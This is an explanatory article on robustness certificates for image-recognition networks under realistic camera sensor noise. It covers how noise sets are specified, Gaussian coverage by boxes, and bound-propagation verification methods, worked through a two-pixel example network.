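# Robustness certificates for neural image perception under realistic sensor noise

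## What a robustness certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every image in a stated set. The set usually consists of one clean image and all the distorted versions of it that noise might produce, and "acceptable" usually means that the network still names the right object. Researchers call the search for such proofs neural network verification, and the programs that do it verifiers. The field takes much from the older practice of proving ordinary software correct, but correct behaviour is harder to define for image recognition. A programmer can define mathematically what a factorial routine should compute, but nobody can write such a definition of a correctly recognised cat, as Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Researchers therefore try to prove narrower properties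 of image networks. The most studied of these is robustness, which means that small changes to the input should not change the output.

Proof is needed because the networks are fragile. Albarghouthi cites work in which light vandalism to a stop sign could make an autonomous vehicle miss it. Grain, haze, blur and dead pixels also alter camera images, without any tampering. Since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in a yearly competition. Thirteen tools took part in the latest round, on more than 3,600 problems, many of them about images (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

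### Scores, margin and noise set

For a verifier, an image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. A greyscale image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, so a digit classifier takes in 784 numbers and returns ten. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Between input and output lie layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The activation that dominates the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

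ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input sum is negative and outputs the sum unchanged when it is positive. As long as no neuron switches between these two cases, the network's scores change linearly with the pixels. Verification is difficult because a large network has a great many of these switches.

Let s_i(x) be the score of class i on image x, and let c be the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

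m(x) = s_c(x) − max s_i(x), with the maximum taken over all i ≠ c

The prediction is correct while the margin is positive and becomes wrong when the margin falls below zero. At zero, two classes tie, and a tie usually counts as a failure.

The noise set is the set of images that the certificate covers. Most tools work on a box, in which each pixel varies independently within its own interval. When all the intervals have the same half-width ε, the box is the set of images x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε, called an ℓ∞ ball. Here x0 is the clean image, and the norm is the largest change in any single pixel. A box can also leave most pixels fixed. In one set of competition problems on VGG-16, a large classifier of everyday photographs, the noise ranges from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

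With N for the noise set, the property to prove is short:

for every image x in N, m(x) > 0

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) measures the margin from the true label. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures it from the label that the network gives to the clean image. The two versions agree whenever the network classifies the clean image correctly. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the second version can still yield a certificate, but it proves that the network gives the same wrong label throughout the noise set.

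Robustness properties for other perception networks have the same form. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the general version, which is that if the input lies in one set, the output must lie in another. For a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, the competition's property is that on every image in the noise set, at least one predicted rectangle still matches the same object, with a confidence above a preset threshold. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so it has one margin per pixel, and the property requires all of these margins, or all those in a region of interest, to stay positive. For a regression network, which returns a quantity such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, the property requires that quantity to stay inside a stated interval.

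### A network with two pixels

The running example is a network small enough to follow by hand. Let x1 and x2 be the amounts by which two pixels have moved from their clean values, so that the clean image is (0, 0). Two ReLU neurons each take both pixels as input:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

and the margin is

m = 1 − h1 − h2

In a two-class example, the correct class has a constant score of 1 and the other has the score h1 + h2. On the clean image, both neurons output 0, so the margin is 1. On the image (0.2, 0.1), they output 0.3 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.6.

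The obvious noise set is the box in which x1 and x2 each lie between −ε and ε. For ε = 1 the property fails, because at (1, 0) both neurons output 1 and the margin is −1. An image like this, which is in the noise set but violates the property, is a counterexample. For a smaller box, checking individual images can't prove that the property holds, because even if they all have a positive margin, infinitely many images remain unchecked.

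### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier takes a network, a noise set and a property. It is sound if it returns "safe" only when the noise set contains no counterexample. Soundness doesn't limit how often a verifier may give up, so a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. A complete verifier is a sound verifier that, given enough time, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for an image with a changed prediction and 0 for an inconclusive run, and a complete verifier as one that never returns 0.

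Papers use "complete" in different ways. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) calls a verifier complete if it raises no false alarms, whether or not it is sound. A program that always returned "safe" would be complete by that definition, but not by the one above.

A sound but incomplete verifier can fail to settle whether a property holds. The property holds exactly when the smallest margin over the noise set is positive, but finding that minimum takes a lot of computation. The verifier instead carries guaranteed ranges through the layers to compute a lower bound on it, which takes less. If the bound is positive, the property holds on the whole set. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang,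 Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs. The first bound was −2.1, and the verifier also returned a possible counterexample. When run through the network, that input satisfied the property, so it was a false alarm. The verifier then split the problem into cases, bounded each one, and found a real counterexample in one of them, which showed that the property did not hold.

A complete verifier removes this doubt, but it can be slow. For the common kinds of network, the decision problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers, all trained specifically to make certification easier, with 10,000 test images each. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, reached no verdict on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000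 seconds per image.

Because of those undecided cases, a network with fewer certificates may still be more robust than one with more. Two of the six networks classify small colour photographs, and their certificates cover a box with ε = 2/255, about two brightness levels of an ordinary digital image. The standard network has certificates for 66.04% of the test images and no verdict on 6.58%, so the share on which it is correct and robust is between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wider network has certificates for 60.28% and no verdict on 14.33%, so its share is between 60.28% and 74.61% and may be the higher of the two.

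Given enough time, a verifier that is complete as well as sound finds a counterexample whenever the property fails. A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, because anyone can do it by running the network once. When two tools disagree, the competition's rules therefore require the one that reports a violation to supply an image on which the network fails. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and an incorrect result loses 150.

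Even a complete verifier checks only one noise set at a time. A proof for the box with ε = 0.1 covers every smaller box around the same image, since the smaller boxes lie inside it, and a counterexample at ε = 1 rules out robustness on every larger box. Finding where the prediction first changes between these two values requires a further search over noise sizes.

### Testing, and attacks that find nothing

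*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) says that testing falls short in safety-critical settings because each test checks only one image. Suppose noise can raise or lower each pixel of an MNIST digit by one brightness level, or leave it unchanged. A digit has 784 pixels, so there are 3^784 possible images, or roughly 10^374. A million passed tests are useful evidence about noise that resembles the test images, but very weak evidence about the worst of the possible images.

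An attack searches for that worst image. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts somewhere in the noise set, follows the slope of the margin downhill in small steps, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the set. If it reaches a negative margin, it has found a counterexample as valid as any from a complete verifier. If it doesn't, a counterexample may still exist. In the two-pixel network, for example, an attack that starts at (−0.5, 0) gets stuck. Both neurons receive −0.5 and output 0, so the margin is 1 and stays at 1 under any small change. The slope is therefore zero and the attack does not move, although the box with ε = 1 contains the counterexample (1, 0). Restarting from random points would soon find a counterexample here, since they make up nearly a third of the box.

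Misclassified images may be far rarer in a larger network, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately built networks where they are rare. They picked a point in the noise set around an image and trained the network to misclassify that point while resisting attacks everywhere else. They also limited the size of the error at the chosen point, because a large error tended to make the point easier to find. Then they discarded every case in which a stronger attack still found a counterexample. This left 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. On all of these problems, the attacks find no counterexample even though the robustness property is false.

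A more thorough search gives stronger evidence of robustness, but not proof. SobolBox, one of the 2026 competitors, samples the noise set evenly, optimises from the most promising samples, and returns "safe" if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, which seems fair. In the main track, 204 of them stood, and the organisers recorded only two incorrect results from the tool. But a "safe" answer stands unless another tool produces a counterexample, so the count does not prove that all 204 were correct.

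There are also images on which attacks and quick proofs both fail. One set of competition problems, on small vision transformers (a newer type of image network), contains only such images. Its proposers removed every image on which 1,000 restarts of projected gradient descent found a counterexample, and every image that a fast bounding method could certify. Only a proof that takes more computation or a better search for counterexamples can determine whether the network is robust on the remaining images.

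### The noise set decides what the proof is about

Albarghouthi counts himself among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification, and his first example illustrates the difficulty. To express that a change in brightness should not alter a prediction, he lets every pixel move by up to 0.1. The resulting set contains slightly brighter and darker versions of the image, but also images in which neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions, which no brightness control produces. It does no harm for a proof to cover these extra images, but a counterexample may be a speckled pattern unrelated to brightness. The proof also does not apply if the lighting changes by 0.15, because the image is then outside the set.

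Two pixels are enough to show both errors. If a sensor's noise changes only the second pixel, by up to 0.9 in either direction, the first stays at its clean value, x1 = 0. The margin is then 1 − |x2|, which never drops below 0.1, so the prediction is safe. A complete verifier given the box with ε = 0.9 will still return a counterexample, such as (0.9, 0), where the margin is −0.8. That counterexample is correct for the box, but the sensor will never produce that image. The second error occurs if a verifier has certified the box with ε = 0.1 and an electrical fault drives the first pixel to 1. The prediction flips, but the certificate is still true because the image lies outside the box.

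Meng and colleagues point out that robustness only has meaning once the scope of the perturbation is clear. If the scope is too small, the result does not reflect how robust the network is. If it is too large, the distorted image may differ so much from the original that a changed label is reasonable, and the counterexample does not show a fault in the network. Neither mistake shows up in the verifier's output, because the verifier takes the noise set as given.

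The output requirement must be specified just as carefully. The YOLO property above requires only that one rectangle still locates the original object. It doesn't limit additional detections, so a network could satisfy it on every image in the noise set and still report a pedestrian who is not there. A braking system that has to avoid false alarms would need a second property, with its own proof.

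## The shapes that sensor noise takes

To certify a network against sensor noise, one must first decide which images the camera could produce. The verification literature gives limited help because it developed mainly around deliberate attacks. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, assign verification to attacks and testing to random corruption, such as blur, brightness changes and transmission errors. A box, which lets every pixel vary independently up to a fixed limit, describes an attacker who can alter pixels at will within that limit well, but a camera's noise depends on how much light reached each pixel and how the electronics and software then processed the signal.

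### From light to raw pixel values

The reference description of camera noise is standard 1288, which the European Machine Vision Association publishes for industrial cameras and image sensors (EMVA, 2021). It describes the signal path through a single pixel. Photons hit the pixel during the exposure, and a fraction of them release electrons. The camera converts the collected charge to a voltage, amplifies it, and rounds it to a whole number, the grey value.

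Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons varies even under constant light. It follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. This shot noise comes from the physics of light and is therefore the same for every camera. The readout circuit and the amplifier add noise that does not depend on the light, which EMVA models as Gaussian. Rounding, or quantisation, adds an error of up to half a grey level in either direction, with a variance of 1/12. Let μ be the mean number of electrons that the light releases, σ_d² the variance of the readout noise in electrons, and K the gain in grey levels per electron. The variance of the grey value is then

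K²μ + K²σ_d² + 1/12

The light raises the mean grey value by Kμ, so the first term is K times the signal, and the variance grows in a straight line with brightness. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a pixel with noise-free value x has

variance = a·x + b

where a is proportional to the gain, and b collects the readout and rounding noise. This is the Poisson-Gaussian model. In 2008, Foi and colleagues published a method that estimates a and b from a single photograph and allows for pixels that have saturated at black or white.

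Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, took thirty raw pictures of the same two bananas with a phone sensor at ISO 1250, a fairly high sensitivity setting. From one picture they estimated the line for the noise variance, ax + b, with a = 0.004315 and b = 0.00005814. The standard deviation of the noise is then about 2 brightness levels out of 255 at black, 12 at mid-grey and 16 at x = 0.9. The noise is this strong because a fully white pixel holds only about 230 electrons, which is 1/a under the model. The single-picture estimate agrees well with the variation across all thirty pictures. Pixels with a mean of 0.3 had a variance of 0.0014, and the line gives 0.00135. Near white the line no longer fits, because pixels saturate and their variance falls.

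Each camera and setting needs its own values of a and b. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) describes a separate calibration for each ISO level and each colour filter on the sensor, with interpolation between the ISO levels. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) calibrates each pixel separately, using pictures taken with the lens covered. The variance of the readout noise differed from pixel to pixel, which a single calibration for the whole sensor misses.

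EMVA's model assumes that noise is independent between pixels, which is usually close to the truth for raw values. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) reports little correlation even between adjacent pixels. Azzari and colleagues found no visible pattern in the noise of their phone sensor, but a second sensor they examined showed mild stripes.

Row noise, which appears as stripes, matters more in low light. It is a random shift that all pixels in a row share because the camera reads them out together. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) adds row noise and black-level error to the noise model. Black-level error occurs when the fixed value that a camera subtracts to represent complete darkness is slightly wrong, which shifts the whole image by the same amount. Low-light processing may then multiply the signal by 100 or 200,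 turning a tiny offset into a visible colour cast. Mohammadi and colleagues trained denoisers on progressively richer noise models. Adding row and rounding noise improved the results on real low-light pictures, and adding black-level error removed much, but not all, of the remaining colour cast. This is indirect evidence about the noise itself, but it suggests that a noise set with only independent pixel noise leaves out something important in low light.

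### From raw values to the finished picture

Most perception networks receive processed images rather than raw sensor values. According to *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021), a typical camera subtracts the black level, then fills in missing colours, reduces noise, adjusts the white balance and converts the colours, and finally applies nonlinear tone adjustments.

Each pixel on the sensor sits under a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. In the common Bayer pattern, half the pixels measure green, a quarter measure red and a quarter measure blue (*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling*, 2025). The camera estimates the other two colours at each pixel from the pixels around it, a process called demosaicing. Neighbouring estimates share some of the same measurements and therefore the same errors, so noise that was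 independent becomes correlated.

*How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024) measures this effect by adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels to simulated raw images and running four demosaicing algorithms on them. With the simplest algorithm, the correlation between horizontally adjacent red values rose from almost zero to 0.42. A better demosaicing algorithm does not make the noise independent again. With a neural network, the same correlation rose only to 0.13, but the correlations between the three colours at the same pixel were 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.25 to 0.48 for the simplest algorithm.

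Finished phone photographs show correlations of similar size. In SIDD, a standard collection of noisy phone pictures, the noise has a correlation of about 0.44 between neighbouring pixels and about 0.36 between colours at the same pixel, according to *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026). *NM-FlowGAN* (2023) reports that the correlation between neighbours hardly changes with the phone or the ISO setting, and attributes the correlation mainly to demosaicing. But *sRGB Real Noise Modeling via Noise-Aware Sampling with Normalizing Flows* (2026) points out that the finished pictures in SIDD come from a simplified processing program rather than the phones' own software, so the agreement between phones may partly reflect that shared program.

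Later steps add more correlation. Noise reduction usually averages neighbouring pixels, colour conversion mixes the three channels, and compression may also contribute. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) compares the noise in repeated pictures of a static scene at an extreme ISO setting. The noise correlation between colour channels was about 0.002 in the raw data, 0.09 in PNG files and 0.5 in JPEG files. EMVA's linear standard therefore excludes cameras that demosaic, denoise or sharpen their output, and a separate module covers cameras that process their images, as EMVA's *Downloads* page explains.

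If the tone curve is the same for the whole picture, it changes each value on its own, so it creates no correlation, but it changes the size of the noise. Suppose the camera raises every value to the power 1/2.2, a common approximation. This stretches dark values and compresses bright ones. For the phone sensor above, the standard deviation at x = 0.05 rises from about 4 levels to 10, while at mid-grey it falls from 12 to 8. The noise is therefore more even in the finished picture than in the raw one, and *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* assumes a single noise level for each finished phone picture.

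### Which noise set each effect needs

Shot noise depends on brightness, so it may seem to need something other than a box. But the noise set belongs to one clean image, in which the brightness of every pixel is fixed. Each pixel therefore has a known standard deviation, and cutting the noise off at t standard deviations gives it an interval of half-width

t · √(a·x + b)

The result is a box with unequal sides. At t = 3, the phone sensor's half-widths are about 6 levels for a black pixel and 36 for a mid-grey one. A fixed tone curve keeps the set a box, because an increasing function maps each interval to an interval. Rounding also produces a box, and it needs no cut-off because its error never exceeds half a level.

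Allowing the box to have unequal sides can determine whether a network can be certified. In the two-pixel network, noise of up to 0.9 in the second pixel alone is safe, but the equal-sided box with ε = 0.9 contains a counterexample. A tool that accepts only a single ε therefore can't certify the network for the actual noise, even though a certificate exists.

Other effects change many pixels together. Row noise adds one number to a whole row, black-level error adds one number to the whole image, and a change in gain multiplies every pixel by the same factor. Haze shifts every pixel towards the same grey by a fraction that depends on its thickness. In each case the noisy image equals the clean one plus a few fixed patterns, each multiplied by a parameter. The parameters vary within a small box, and the resulting images form a stretched, flat copy of that box inside the much larger space of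 all images. For a 28 × 28 digit, row noise has 28 parameters, while a box over the pixels has 784. If the two pixels of the running example lie in the same row, row noise produces only images of the form (s, s), which form a diagonal line. An encoding can represent such a set exactly for a verifier.

Correlated Gaussian noise produces an ellipsoid. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances, and v is the vector of changes to the pixels, all changes with

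vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v ≤ r²

are at least as likely as any change outside, and r sets the size of the region. Two neighbouring pixels with equal variance and the SIDD correlation of 0.44 give an ellipse about 1.6 times as long in the direction where both pixels brighten as in the direction where one brightens and the other darkens. Colour noise can be more lopsided. After demosaicing with the neural network, the noise at a single pixel was almost five times as strong along the light–dark axis as along the weakest colour axis. A box around such an ellipsoid includes many colour changes that the camera is very unlikely to produce.

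Blur, motion and changes of tone also have few parameters, but their images lie on a curve or a curved surface. For example, a tone curve may raise every pixel value to an unknown power between 0.5 and 2. Two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.8 then become (0.45, 0.89) at one end of the range and (0.04, 0.64) at the other. The midpoint of these two images is (0.24, 0.77), which no exponent produces, because when the first pixel is 0.24 the second is 0.82. A verifier that replaced the curve with a straight line would therefore check the wrong images. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial study of a wildfire detector, describes sensor blur by four parameters that each vary in an interval. A nonlinear blur function turns them into an image.

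Dead or stuck pixels change a few values by a large amount and leave the rest unchanged. EMVA does not fix a threshold at which a pixel counts as defective, because some applications tolerate outliers that others can't. If the positions of the faulty pixels are known, the set is a box in which only those pixels vary. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives an example from a robot's depth camera, where the values in a damaged patch of 32 × 32 pixels vary by up to 0.3. In one tested situation, this affected the robot's behaviour more badly than a box that changed every pixel by up to 0.08. If the positions are unknown, the set is a union of many small boxes. Three faulty pixels in a 784-pixel image of a digit can be placed in about 80 million ways.

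A real picture combines several of these effects. Suppose row noise shifts both pixels of the running example by the same amount, up to 0.2, and readout noise then shifts each pixel independently by up to 0.1. The smallest box containing every possible combined shift has ε = 0.3. That box includes (0.3, −0.3), where the two shifts differ by 0.6, although the camera can make them differ by at most 0.2.

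### How much Gaussian noise a box contains

Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large. A camera limits its output to the range from black to white, but a noise set that covered every possible outcome would still contain every possible image, and no useful classifier could give the same answer on all of them. A box can therefore cover only part of the noise, and the practical question is how much.

Suppose an image has d values, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most t. One value stays within tσ of its clean value with probability 2Φ(t) − 1, so all of them do with probability

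(2Φ(t) − 1)^d

This is hard to achieve when d is large. For a box to contain the noise 99% of the time on an image with d = 3,072 values, each value can leave its interval only about once in 300,000 pictures. t must then be about 4.65, so a certificate at half-width ε covers noise only up to σ = ε/4.65. The table gives the results for several image sizes.

| Image | Values d | t for 99% | Largest σ at ε = 2/255 | Largest σ at ε = 8/255 |
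|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | 2.81 | 0.71/255 | 2.85/255 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 4.36 | 0.46/255 | 1.83/255 |
| 32 × 32 colour photograph | 3,072 | 4.65 | 0.43/255 | 1.72/255 |
| Input to VGG-16 | 150,528 | 5.40 | 0.37/255 | 1.48/255 |

These noise levels are low for a phone camera. *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* estimates that σ in the finished SIDD pictures ranges from 3.28/255 to 38.12/255. Even for the cleanest picture, a box on 3,072 values would need ε of about 15/255 to contain the noise. With the phone sensor's mid-grey noise of 12/255, about 87% of the values in a picture would lie outside a box with ε = 2/255. The network might still classify nearly all such pictures correctly, since random noise seldom resembles the worst case. But the certificate does not cover them, and a direct bound on the failure probability would be more useful.

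The calculation assumes independent noise, but the noise in finished pictures is correlated. Correlation does not reduce the coverage. Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that a box centred on the mean contains correlated Gaussian noise at least as often as independent noise with the same variances. In the extreme case, where all the values move together, t falls to 2.58. A certificate at 8/255 would then cover σ up to 3.1/255, still just below the noise level of the cleanest SIDD picture.

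Shrinking the image helps more, because it averages the noise. A network with a 32 × 32 input usually receives a reduced version of a larger photograph. Averaging blocks of 8 × 8 independent values divides the standard deviation by eight, which would lower mid-grey noise from 12/255 to 1.5/255. A certificate at 8/255 could cover that noise, but one at 2/255 could not. Noise that is positively correlated between neighbours shrinks less. The σ in the table must therefore be measured on the image that enters the network, after all processing and resizing.

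The result also depends on the tails of the distribution. *Rawgment* (2022) describes a calibration with 100 pictures per setting, in which, at most pixel positions, statistical tests did not reject a Gaussian distribution. But a hundred readings give very little information about an event that happens once in 300,000. *LiteKD-Net* (2026) instead models readout noise with a Tukey lambda distribution, whose shape parameter λ controls how often large errors occur. When λ is close to zero, this is approximately the logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian near the centre but has heavier tails. With logistic noise of the same standard deviation, 99% coverage of 3,072 values needs t of about 7.3 instead of 4.65, and a certificate at 2/255 covers σ only up to 0.27/255.

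## Proving safety by bounding every neuron

Bound propagation computes a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin in the noise set. It works through the network layer by layer and gives each neuron a range that contains its output for every input in that set. The main difficulty is that neurons depend on the same pixels. A method that ignores this is fast, but its bound can fall far below the true smallest margin.

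Each of the two neurons in the two-pixel network is either on or off, so h1 + h2 always equals 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 2·x1. None of these exceeds 2ε on the box of half-width ε, and h1 + h2 equals 2ε at the image (ε, 0). The true minimum margin is therefore 1 − 2ε, so the prediction is safe for every ε below 1/2.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method, interval bound propagation or IBP, keeps one interval per neuron. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in terms of each interval's centre μ and radius r. For a layer with weight matrix W and constants b,

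new centre = W·μ + b

new radius = |W|·r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values appear because, in the worst case for a neuron, every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the sum furthest. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the interval of its output. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

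In the two-pixel network, both pixels have centre 0 and radius ε. Each neuron receives a sum between −2ε and 2ε and outputs a value between 0 and 2ε. Adding the upper bounds gives h1 + h2 ≤ 4ε, so the margin is at least 1 − 4ε, and IBP certifies the box for ε below 1/4.

Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each vary between −ε and ε, and a network adds the outputs of two neurons, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each neuron outputs at most 2ε, so intervals bound the sum by 4ε. That is twice the true maximum, because reaching 4ε would require the second pixel to be at both ends of its interval at once. Albarghouthi gives an extreme case, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, intervals give a range from −1 to 1. In a deep network, this error can grow from layer to layer until the final interval is too wide to prove anything.

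### Linear bounds and back-substitution

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the neurons before it, so contributions from the same pixel can cancel. The CROWN family of verifiers, which includes the 2026 competition winner, uses this method.

The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the activations need a relaxation. Suppose a ReLU receives a value z between l and u. If l ≥ 0, its output h equals z, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0. Both cases are exact. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning that it is on for some images in the noise set and off for others. Its graph then has a bend at zero. The smallest convex shape that contains the graph is a triangle with three sides:

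h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower side has two lines, but linear bound propagation can use only one lower line at a time. It can also use any line between them, h ≥ αz with a slope α from 0 to 1, as Shmuel and Katz (2026) explain in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin, which it writes as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output that has a negative weight by its upper line and each output that has a positive weight by its lower line. Either replacement can only lower the result, so the expression remains a valid lower bound. Next it writes every z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, collects the terms, and repeats the replacement. This is back-substitution. It ends when only pixels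 remain:

m ≥ c + a1·x1 + a2·x2 + …

Here each x is a pixel's change from its clean value. If pixel i can change by up to ε_i, the smallest value of the right-hand side is c minus the sum of all |a_i|·ε_i. Unequal half-widths, which are needed for shot noise, therefore require no extra computation.

The triangle needs values for l and u, so the verifier must bound the earlier neurons before it can bound the margin. It can run a separate back-substitution for each neuron, which is accurate but slow in a wide network, or take the bounds from IBP.

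In the two-pixel network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε for both neurons, and the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + ε. Adding the two lines gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2ε = x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε

The second pixel has cancelled. The margin is at least 1 − 3ε, which certifies the box for ε below 1/3.

The remaining error comes from the upper line, which touches the ReLU only at its two ends. On the image (ε, 0), each neuron receives ε and outputs ε, but the line allows 1.5ε. The two excesses of 0.5ε add up to the difference between the bound of 3ε and the true value of 2ε.

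How much a better relaxation helps depends on the noise set. If the sensor's noise changes only the second pixel, by up to 0.9, the true minimum margin is 0.1. IBP bounds each neuron above by 0.9 and the margin below by −0.8, so it cannot prove robustness. Linear relaxation gives the upper bounds h1 ≤ (x2 + 0.9)/2 and h2 ≤ (−x2 + 0.9)/2. These add up to 0.9 for every x2, which proves that the margin is at least 0.1.

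### Choosing the lower slopes

The slope α made no difference above because both neurons lower the margin, so only their upper lines count. Suppose instead that the same two neurons raise it and that the first pixel is also connected directly to the output:

m = 0.1 + h1 + h2 − x1

This margin is never below 0.1, since h1 + h2 is at least as large as both 0 and 2·x1. With the same slope α for both neurons, back-substitution gives

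m ≥ 0.1 + (2α − 1)·x1 ≥ 0.1 − |2α − 1|·ε

A common fixed rule sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines. Here both choices leave the same area, and both certify safety only for ε below 0.1. With α = 1/2, the pixel cancels out of the bound, which is then exact for every ε.

A large network has a slope for each unstable neuron, and the best values depend on one another. α-CROWN searches for them by gradient ascent, raising the bound in small steps. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team describes optimising the bounds of the intermediate layers together with the final bound, which helps because a narrower range for an early neuron gives a tighter triangle.

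### Zonotopes and star sets

Another way to keep track of shared pixels is to push a whole shape forward through the network. A zonotope represents every neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables e1, e2, …, each of which varies between −1 and 1. Two neurons that contain the same variable vary together. Albarghouthi gives an example with two scores, 2 + e1 and 4 + e1 + e2. Their ranges, 1 to 3 and 2 to 6, overlap, so comparing the ranges doesn't show which score is higher. But their difference is 2 + e2, which is at least 1, so the second score is always higher.

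Weighted sums of zonotopes are again zonotopes. For an unstable ReLU, the method encloses the graph in a parallelogram whose upper and lower sides both have slope λ = u/(u − l). It multiplies the incoming expression by λ, adds η = u(1 − λ)/2 to the centre, and adds a new variable with coefficient η to cover the height of the parallelogram. In the two-pixel network, x1 = ε·e1 and x2 = ε·e2, while λ = 1/2 and η = ε/2. The outputs are

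h1 = ε/2 + (ε/2)(e1 + e2) + (ε/2)·e3

h2 = ε/2 + (ε/2)(e1 − e2) + (ε/2)·e4

Their sum is ε + ε·e1 + (ε/2)(e3 + e4). Its maximum is 3ε, the same as with linear bounds. Its minimum is −ε because the parallelogram extends below zero, even though a ReLU cannot output a negative number. Each unstable neuron also adds a variable, so implementations merge or remove some variables to limit computation.

Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and shared variables, but its linear inequalities can constrain several variables together instead of confining each to its own interval. It can therefore store all three sides of the ReLU triangle, including both lower lines. On the modified network above, a star set proves the exact minimum of 0.1 without searching for slopes. However, finding a neuron's range requires solving a linear program, whereas with a zonotope it takes only a sum of absolute values.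 Albarghouthi mentions ImageStars, a version of this representation for convolutional image networks. On the original two-pixel network, a star set still gives 3ε because the error comes from the upper line, which every method so far either uses or loosens.

### The limit on treating neurons one at a time

The triangle is the smallest convex shape around a single ReLU. A method that relaxes each neuron separately therefore cannot certify the two-pixel network beyond ε = 1/3, however long it runs. In 2019, Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

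Ordinary networks can have this problem too. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, discuss a network that returns the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, computed as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The largest possible output is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Earlier work had shown that no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, whatever its formula, has exact bounds under single-neuron relaxations.

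A constraint that involves several neurons can remove the error. In the two-pixel network, the on and off cases listed at the start show that h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε for every image in the box. Adding this inequality to the triangles certifies the box up to the true limit of 1/2. But finding it required checking every on/off combination, and a group of k neurons can have 2^k of them. Verifiers therefore have to restrict the groups or use weaker constraints.

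No amount of effort on such constraints gives a complete verifier. Mao and colleagues prove that, for any fixed convex relaxation, there are networks on which its error is arbitrarily large. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, and a first layer with outputs u1 and u2. The layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at the midpoint but at least 1 on every pair the first layer can produce. Even the tightest convex relaxation of each whole layer therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0, while the true minimum is 1. Scaling up the output weights increases the error without limit.

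Relaxing several layers jointly does not help in general unless the relaxation spans the whole network. Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network for which layer-by-layer bounds are exact. Their construction uses the minimum and maximum that a verifier is trying to find, so the result is theoretical rather than practical. Verifiers usually close the gap by splitting the problem into cases. Mao and colleagues show that, in the worst case, multi-neuron constraints never need more cases than single-neuron ones, and sometimes need exponentially fewer.

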